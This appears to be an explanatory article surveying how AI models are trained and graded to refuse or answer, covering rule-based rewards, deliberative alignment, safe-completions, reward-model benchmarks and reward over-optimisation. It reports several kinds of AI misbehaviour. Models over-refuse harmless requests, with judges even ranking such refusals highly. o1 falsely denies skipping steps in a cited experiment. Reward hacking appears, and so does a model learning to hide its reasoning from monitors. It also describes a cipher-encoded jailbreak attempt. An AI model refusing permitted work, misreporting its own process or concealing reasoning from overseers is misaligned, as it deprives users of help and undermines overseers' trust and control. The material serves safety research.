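The model trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. It apologised and declined, for example, when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Rule-Based Rewards removed most of these over-refusals but allowed a few more unsafe replies. Safety followed the same pattern on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training, classified 95.2% of the replies as safe for the rule-trained model, 98.8% for the model with human labels and 85.7% for the helpful-only model.

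Llama Guard's verdict is useful because the other measurements were close to the training signal. The team's automatic tests used the same propositions as the reward, and its human judges knew the safety policy extremely well, so both could show only that the model followed the policy.

The rules could also correct a reward model that was too cautious. When the team added them to the reward model trained on human labels, over-refusals by a medium-sized policy model fell by 16 percentage points.

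Policies trained with small graders, by contrast, refused in good style but too often. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless prompts, compared with 5% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. Recognising an apology is presumably easier than recognising a complete and accurate answer, so a weak grader rewards refusing more reliably than helping.

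In the paper's samples, the rule-trained model gave the same boilerplate reply to a request for malware and a request for a bomb, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." Two samples are too few to show how common this was, but the rules for hard refusals don't reward variety or fitting the reply to the request.

Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where quality is less easily broken down into yes-or-no questions. Rubrics extend the approach to such open-ended answers by giving a judge model a list of weighted criteria to check one by one.

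### A judge with the safety policy in front of it

With Rule-Based Rewards, only the reward contains the rules. The policy has to work them out from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the text to the policy itself. OpenAI developed it for the o-series, a family of models that reason in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought. Training has four steps:

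1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model answers safety-related prompts with the relevant part of the safety policy in its instructions, so its reasoning refers to the rules. A judge model, which also has the text, filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model thereby learns the contents of the rules and how to apply them.
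4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's new answers against the safety policy, and the scores serve as the reward.

The second and third steps resemble the context distillation that Meta used for Llama 2, except that here the model also learns to reason about the instruction. The fourth step replaces the propositions and fitted weights with a single model that is given the rules and rates how well an answer follows them. Mu and colleagues had found language models less accurate on broad tasks like this, so the method relies on a stronger judge. But it lets OpenAI change a rule by editing text, without designing new propositions or labelling answers by hand.

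In one of OpenAI's examples of the resulting behaviour, a user encodes a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The hidden question is how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question, recognises the attempt to get around its training and works through the rule against facilitating wrongdoing. The user sees only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

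OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. These models differ from o1 in much more than safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from the judge, from knowledge of the rules or from time to reason.

### Why the judge does not see the reasoning

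During reinforcement learning, the judge receives only the prompt and the final answer. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, this is because penalising a model for what appears in its chain of thought can teach it to hide those thoughts while still acting on them.

Suppose a judge did read the reasoning, and gave a low score whenever the model considered helping with a bomb. The model could raise its score by no longer considering it, or by leaving those sentences out of its reasoning and giving the same answer as before. If the judge scored both the same, training would reward them equally, and the second would deprive the developer of a warning sign. OpenAI had an interest in keeping that sign because it was also working on ways to monitor chains of thought for deception.

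Hiding the reasoning has a drawback too, because the judge can't check what an answer claims about how the model reached it. Halstead and Westover looked for false claims of this kind in an informal experiment. They asked o1 and an earlier version, o1-preview, to work through a factorisation program by hand without skipping any steps, and then to report whether they had skipped any. According to the researchers, OpenAI had left the reinforcement learning stage out of o1-preview's training. They tried five versions of the prompt, about 30 times each. In one, o1-preview admitted to taking shortcuts in 19 runs and falsely denied it in 9, while o1 falsely denied it in all 30. In the other four versions, o1 also made false denials more often than o1-preview.

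This fits the idea that a judge that sees only answers will reward a convincing false report, but it is weak evidence because o1 and o1-preview may differ in other ways. Halstead and Westover also suggest that the model may have misapplied the honesty rule, which users' instructions can sometimes override. Their prompts had nothing to do with refusals, but the same problem arises with refusals. A judge can tell whether a refusal gives a polite and plausible reason, but not whether that reason played any part in the decision to refuse.

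*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards safe reasoning along with a safe answer. Its analysis suggests that reasoning models distinguish safe from unsafe more reliably in their final answers than in their reasoning, a mismatch that a reward for the answer alone may leave in place. The paper's method, SARA, uses a judge model to assess both parts and aims to make them consistent. However, rewarding the reasoning also creates the incentive for concealment that BlueDot Impact describes.

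*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) also criticises deliberative alignment, but for relying on lists of code-like rules. It argues that the right decision often depends on the specific situation, so its method, CADA, trains models to reason from cases.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

When OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, it instructed the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and based the reward on whether the model had refused correctly. Neither option suited the fireworks question, because a full answer was risky and a flat refusal was unhelpful. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues kept the method's overall structure but changed what the model learns to do and what earns a reward.

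In supervised fine-tuning, the model now learns to choose among three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests in full and partly complies with requests on restricted topics. If it can't safely meet any part of a request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour. Under the old rules, the model refused if the prompt looked like a request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting. The user's intent still matters in one case. If somebody says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse politely, even if the information they want is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

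In reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. They supply the safety score s and the helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation of the safety policy sets s to 0, while a minor or borderline one only lowers it. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

An answer can earn a high h in two ways. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's wider goals and well-being with relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. The second route matters when the safety policy rules out the first, because otherwise every refusal would have a helpfulness score near zero. The following numbers are illustrative:

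| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, mostly unsafe | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Adding the scores would also have ranked the partial answer first, at 1.60 against 1.10 and 1.05, but it would give a wholly unsafe answer a score of 1.0 just for being helpful.

The bottom of the ranking is more worrying, because the mostly unsafe answer earns twice as much as the bare refusal. In general, a perfectly safe refusal beats a perfectly helpful answer only if the refusal's helpfulness score is higher than the answer's safety score. This isn't a problem if the safety grader correctly gives a dangerous answer 0, but if it scores the answer as a borderline case and gives it 0.1, the dangerous answer will earn more than a bare refusal.

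Even under the same safety policy, what the model learns therefore depends on how much credit the graders give a good refusal. If the helpfulness grader gave 0.7 to a refusal with a few sensible alternatives, that refusal would score higher than the partial answer, and training would teach the model to redirect people it could safely have helped. If the grader gave the same refusal 0.2, the model would learn to look for something it could answer.

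The new reward also encourages a different style of refusal. In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The reply declines, mentions "the obvious ethical issues" and the legal consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. Rule-Based Rewards called for a brief refusal when a user requested help with a crime, so the additional content would have counted against this reply. Safe-completion training can reward the same content as indirect help. A model optimised for the older template would tend towards curt replies, while the newer template may lead to unrequested advice.

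### Testing safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, where "dual-use" means that the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

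The clearest evidence comes from comparing two models, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse or comply, and the other to give safe-completions. When graded against the safety policy, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses were also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and they scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a four-point scale.

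That last gain comes partly from the grading scale, which gave 1 point to a hard refusal, 2 to a reply that offers safety education, 3 to a partial answer or useful alternatives and 4 to a full answer. A model that replaces "I can't help with that" with a paragraph of safety advice gains a point, even if the advice is of no use to the person who asked. The improvement shows that the model learned the behaviour OpenAI rewarded, but not whether people value it. Asking users what they think of partial compliance is one way to find out.

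Human reviewers provided a more independent check. Between three and five of them compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Models compared | Responses rated safe | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion model / refusal-trained model | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Thinking / o3 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.32 |

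The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, the difference in safety was small but statistically significant, and the safe-completion model produced a third fewer responses that the reviewers rated clearly unsafe. The reviewers also preferred its responses when weighing helpfulness and safety together.

GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, improved on o3 by more than we would expect from the matched pair. Its safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 also had a different architecture and training data, and greater general ability, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to its safety training.

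The same caution applies to the results on biological risk. Most of the 620 prompts could draw out information useful for causing harm, while some were harmless and only looked dangerous. The models in the matched pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The released models differed more, with 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages describe how severe the unsafe answers were, not how often they occurred.

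A reward that grades violations by severity would probably produce milder failures. A model that misjudges a request will often give away too little to be of much use if it keeps its answer general, whereas one that simply complies will give away everything.

The one setback in the matched pair was that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues consider these extra failures likely to be less severe, and they found a shift from high- to low-severity harm across malicious prompts overall. The method could still plausibly have caused the extra failures, because a model that tries to say something useful to a person with harmful intentions can leak information that a flat refusal would not.

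All of these tests compare finished models. The paper has no curve of safety or helpfulness over the course of training, so readers cannot tell whether quality was still rising, had levelled off or had begun to fall when training stopped. OpenAI presents safe-completions as the successor to Rule-Based Rewards in its summary of the work by Yuan and colleagues. The evidence suggests that the newer reward is a better target than training on refusals, but how well it works under heavier optimisation is still unknown.

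### Anthropic's constitution as a source of rankings

Anthropic also derives part of its training data from a written document. In January 2026 it replaced the list of separate principles in its earlier constitution with a long text that explains the reasons behind them and sets firm rules for only a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic says Claude uses this text to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can help train later versions. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode with Anthropic's head of personality alignment, also discusses the text's role in supervised and reinforcement learning.

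Such a ranking can serve the same purpose as the AI labels in the original Constitutional AI. The ranking model has to use more judgement with the newer document, because it must work out from general reasons whether a refusal or a careful partial answer is better. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the rankings become a reward, and it gives no refusal results that could be compared with those from OpenAI's methods.

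## Do reward models rank refusals as people do?

Leading reward models pick the right reply in roughly 90% or more of safety tests, but they often give low scores to the kind of refusal that users mind least. The difference comes partly from what the tests measure and partly from what users can judge.

### How users rate five kinds of reply

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States put questions to four chatbots and rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded innocent, but participants had to imagine a particular purpose for asking them. For example, when the question asked for common methods of preventing network intrusions, some participants imagined that they were protecting their employer's network, and others that they were planning to hack into one.

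GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance. Each participant saw full answers to four questions and a different kind of refusal to each of the other four. The table gives the change in the average rating compared with a full answer, on a seven-point scale:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
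| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than 50% on every measure compared with a direct refusal, which is the paper's headline result.

The result applies only to partial compliance in the study's narrow sense, meaning a vague reply that does not openly refuse. GPT-5's safe-completion about the fireworks circuit counts as redirection, which did only somewhat better than a direct refusal.

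### What the ratings leave out

Participants liked full answers best, even when the purpose was malicious. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's most detailed regression shows that a malicious purpose lowered the ethical rating of a full answer by only about 0.3 points. A developer who followed these ratings alone would train a model to answer everything.

Participants' purpose affected how they saw refusals. A direct refusal lowered the ethical rating by about 3.1 points for participants with a benign purpose and 1.7 for those with a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that malicious users react more strongly to refusals, but their regression can't support this. It includes a separate term for whether the guardrail worked as intended, which in their design is determined entirely by the purpose and the type of reply, so the regression can't separate the three effects.

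The transparency ratings are also limited because users can report how a reply felt but can't rate an omission they don't know about. They rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, although partial compliance was the only type of refusal that concealed that it was a refusal.

Participants also could not judge whether a partial answer leaves out enough to prevent harm. The questions were neutral and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content, so there was nothing dangerous to withhold. Nor did the ratings include the views of people a hacker might hurt. The study is good evidence of how refusals come across to users, at least in single exchanges with people playing a role, but a safety policy also needs evidence about harm.

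### How reward models score the same kinds of reply

The team then scored the five kinds of reply with five open reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. They gave each model the question alone, with a benign purpose added, or with a malicious purpose added. Besides their own questions, they used 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context.

A malicious purpose reversed the reward models' rankings for the innocent-sounding questions, so that direct and explained refusals scored best instead of full and partial answers. The models agreed less on CASE-Bench, where QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a Tulu model ranked the full answer first whatever the purpose.

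The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals on both sets of questions, and several ranked direct refusals highest when the purpose was malicious. This is likely because of how the training comparisons are made. Vague replies usually lose when annotators compare answers for helpfulness, and comparisons for harmlessness mostly set a direct refusal against a harmful answer, so neither kind of data would teach a reward model that a vague answer can be useful.

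The low scores for partial compliance may be justified. A vague reply to an innocent question is worse than a full one, and a firm refusal is a reasonable response to someone who says they plan to break into a network. But training a policy on such scores does little to encourage partial compliance. Nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested used it less often than other kinds of refusal, which is consistent with this, though the models may not have been trained on similar rewards.

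### Pairs where refusing is right and pairs where it is wrong

Benchmarks fix the right answer in advance, so they don't need to measure what users like. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with one better and one worse reply. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better reply higher, so random guessing scores 50%.

The safety section has 740 pairs. The refusal is the better reply in 490 of them and the answer is in the other 250. Those 250 come from XSTest, a dataset that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, much like the question about killing a Linux process. XSTest also supplies 154 of the pairs where refusing is right, and comparing the two groups reveals very different habits:

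| Model | Correct when it should favour refusing | Correct when it should favour answering |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 66.2% | 94.8% |

Starling usually distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Qwen, a chat model whose word probabilities the team converted into rewards, tends to score refusals above answers, and UltraRM tends to do the opposite.

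A hypothetical example shows how a lean towards refusals can raise a reward model's accuracy on pairs where refusing is right and lower it on pairs where answering is right. Suppose that, on both kinds of pair, the correct reply's score minus the wrong reply's is spread evenly between −1 and 3 points. The difference is positive three-quarters of the time, so the model gets 75% of each kind right. Adding 1 point to the score of every refusal shifts the range to between 0 and 4 where refusing is right, which raises accuracy to 100%. Where answering is right, the range becomes −2 to 2 and accuracy falls to 50%.

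With RewardBench's mix of pairs, the model's overall accuracy has risen from 75% to 83%, even though it has become no better at recognising harm. A model that always chose the refusal would get 66% of the pairs right.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by offering four replies to each prompt, which reduces the score from guessing to 25%. But each of the 450 safety items, as the paper describes them, has one noncompliant reply and three compliant ones, so a reward model that always favoured refusing would get full marks. The safety score therefore can't detect a bias towards refusing, although the XSTest pairs in the first benchmark could.

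This matters for interpreting the paper's high safety scores. Among the leading models, safety accuracy ranges from 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, to 96.9% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked full answers first on CASE-Bench even when the request had a malicious purpose, scores 95.8% on safety here. The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues had asked for full answers that stayed within ethical standards. A reward model can therefore reliably reject harmful answers without being useful for deciding how to handle borderline requests.

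### A harmless request and a highly ranked refusal

The same problem arises when a language model serves as the judge during training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agent made four attempts at each task, and a judge model compared every pair. Each attempt earned 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie.

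In one training example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge's instructions say that an agent should not refuse harmless tasks, and that helping is better than refusing in borderline cases. The judge nevertheless ranked a refusal second:

| Attempt | Points | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a research file and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Refuses because of medical risk | 2.0 | +0.5 |
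| Gives a general summary from memory | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Lists frequency ranges from memory | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Under GRPO, which the team used, these points alone would teach the agent to refuse this harmless request more often.

The judge's preferences weren't transitive either. The file summary beat the refusal and the refusal beat the general summary, but the judge called the two summaries a tie. No set of individual scores can reproduce all three verdicts, so a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on them would have to contradict at least one. Adding up the points still produces a ranking, but it hides the inconsistency.

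The order in which the attempts were shown may have affected some of these verdicts. In one training run, the judge chose the attempt shown first about 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, which gives no attempt a systematic advantage but leaves noise in the reward.

The sound therapy case was chosen to illustrate leftover caution, so it doesn't show how often such rankings occur. Training also didn't make every agent more cautious. Phi-4, which had refused unusually often at the start, went from refusing 43% of harmless tasks to refusing 19%. Refusals of harmless tasks rose for the other three open models, in one case from 13% to 23%. These figures come from a single training run per model.

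### When a reward model contradicts its own training data

A reward model can also disagree with the people whose choices it learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and other data. In 26% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, the model gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected.

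An earlier version, trained without HH-RLHF, ranked 43% of the pairs differently from the annotators. The additional training helped overall, but it also changed the rankings of 8% of the pairs from right to wrong.

Doubtful labels probably explain part of the disagreement. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo assess the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference in 73% of the pairs. Where it favoured one response, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked wrongly. This fits the earlier evidence of confusing labels in HH-RLHF, but it doesn't prove the annotators wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could share a bias.

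Tone had a smaller effect. When the team used another language model to rewrite 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. New disagreements were more likely when the rewrite made the rejected response sound more positive or the preferred one less positive. Two refusals with the same content might therefore get different scores because one sounds more positive, although the study didn't test refusals separately.

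### Social bias and the wording of the test

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on matters the benchmark covers thinly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their performance on other datasets. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

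The correlation was 0.67 for choosing safe replies over unsafe ones and 0.56 for avoiding racial stereotypes. It was −0.37 for avoiding gender stereotypes, which could be due to chance. The benchmark score was also unrelated to how strongly a model favored "he" or "she" in sentences about people's occupations.

An average can hide such biases. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model favoured the stereotypical sentence in 64% of gender pairs and 43% of race pairs. These largely cancelled out, so the figure for all pairs was about 51%, which looks neutral.

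The results also changed with the template, the wording that surrounds each test item. In one test, the reward model has to score a morally acceptable action higher than a nearly identical unacceptable one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the 24 models (95.0), did so in 39% of pairs when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable and the reply was the action itself. It did so in 99.6% of pairs when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action. The lower figure was due much more to the awkward format than to any failure to distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

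Adding an instruction to complete the sentence had a smaller effect on the pronoun test, reducing the share of pairs in which the Skywork model favoured the male version from 73% to 61%. Some changes of this kind are noise, because changing only the batch size altered 2% to 20% of decisions on this test, depending on the model.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't vary the template for their safety pairs, so their experiment doesn't show how much refusal scores depend on it. Still, a low score on a single template is weak evidence that a reward model has the wrong preferences.

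### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

The answer depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models. Each one picked the best of 16 answers from the same language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. None of the seven tests was about refusals, so a developer can't use this figure to predict which reward model will choose the best refusal.

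The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team used PPO with 17 different reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference data.

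Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse. They had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3, a family of open models. Both families descend from the same base model, but the difference in later training was enough to hurt performance. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy was training on. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

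Best-of-n sampling resembles the benchmark because the reward model only ranks answers from a fixed policy, whereas PPO changes the policy during training.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose one reward model scores a partial answer 0.1 points above a refusal and another scores it 3 points above. Both rank the pair correctly. Under the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.25, the first reward model multiplies the odds of the partial answer over the refusal by 1.5 and the second by about 160,000. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and others, which found that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy.

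*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the performance of the policies trained with them. Top models differ little in accuracy, so other factors can easily outweigh those differences, and the result doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to this popular benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

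Their PPO comparison is also limited because, for each reward model, they reported the best policy from any point in training, across several training settings. This shows how good the policy became at its peak, but not how long it stayed that good. Two reward models could look equally good even if one ruined the policy soon after the peak.

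## How does quality change as optimisation against a reward model goes on?

To see what happens after the peak, researchers have to measure quality repeatedly as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model instead of human judges. Most later work on over-optimisation builds on their curves.

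### A gold model in place of people

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. It kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as optimisation went on.

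One of the paper's samples is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 draws, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 draws, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and at 30,000 draws the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward smoothly rises, levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

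### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root works better as a distance. For best-of-n sampling nobody has to measure it, because it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Sixteen draws come to 1.8 nats, 1,000 draws to 5.9 and 60,000 to 10.0. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the following formula fitted the best-of-n results:

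R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α is the rate at which quality improves at the start, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
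| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few draws, and quality changes little near its peak, so a developer who stops anywhere between 16 and 1,000 draws loses little. By 60,000 draws, a third of the gain is gone. According to the formula, quality returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws.

Reinforcement learning needed a different formula:

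R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here the slope is α − β − β log d. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. It returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the new results well when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000 draws.

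KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the last step's policy, so it reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher.

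The pattern has held up with newer models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that quality still rises and then falls in ordinary best-of-n sampling, and counters this by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Even a modest change in β has a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

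More comparisons helped too, although α and β didn't follow a clean trend as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

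The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

Adding a KL penalty is standard practice, but when Gao and colleagues trained with several penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, which a developer could also achieve by ending training sooner. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but had no measurable benefit for the gold reward. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the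 peak in gold reward only when the developer already has some idea of where that peak is.

### Errors that cost quality without making it fall

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself explain why the curve turns down. Suppose that the proxy score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Take a response with a proxy score of 4. Quality and error have the same distribution, so neither can be expected to account for more of the total than the other, and the average quality of such responses is 2. Half of any gain in the proxy score is therefore real, however high the score goes:

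| Draws | Proxy score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Quality if we could choose by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The error matters a lot because the highest-scoring draw is always worse than its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. But true quality still goes up with every extra draw.

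Gao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of the gain is real. Because their own curves do fall, they conclude that something else must be involved.

Letting quality and error depend on each other doesn't help as long as both are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the real share when quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c:

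(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is still a fixed share, so quality plotted against the proxy score is a straight line, and no choice of numbers makes it rise and then fall. The line slopes downwards only if c is below −a, in which case the proxy is misleading from the first step.

How quality changes during optimisation depends on the errors in the particular reward model, which some accounts overlook. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual drop in quality "a structural guarantee" when the scoring system is flawed. Khalaf and colleagues describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but their own analysis lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

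The loss from ordinary independent error is called regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest players will be good but not the best available.

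### Heavy-tailed errors

A heavy-tailed error distribution can bend the curve of quality against optimisation. Extreme values are rare in such a distribution, but much more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If errors have a heavy tail and quality doesn't, an enormous proxy score almost always comes from an enormous error.

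*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty offers no protection in this case. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit by producing a few absurdly overrated responses slightly more often. Suppose that, under the starting policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, getting scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

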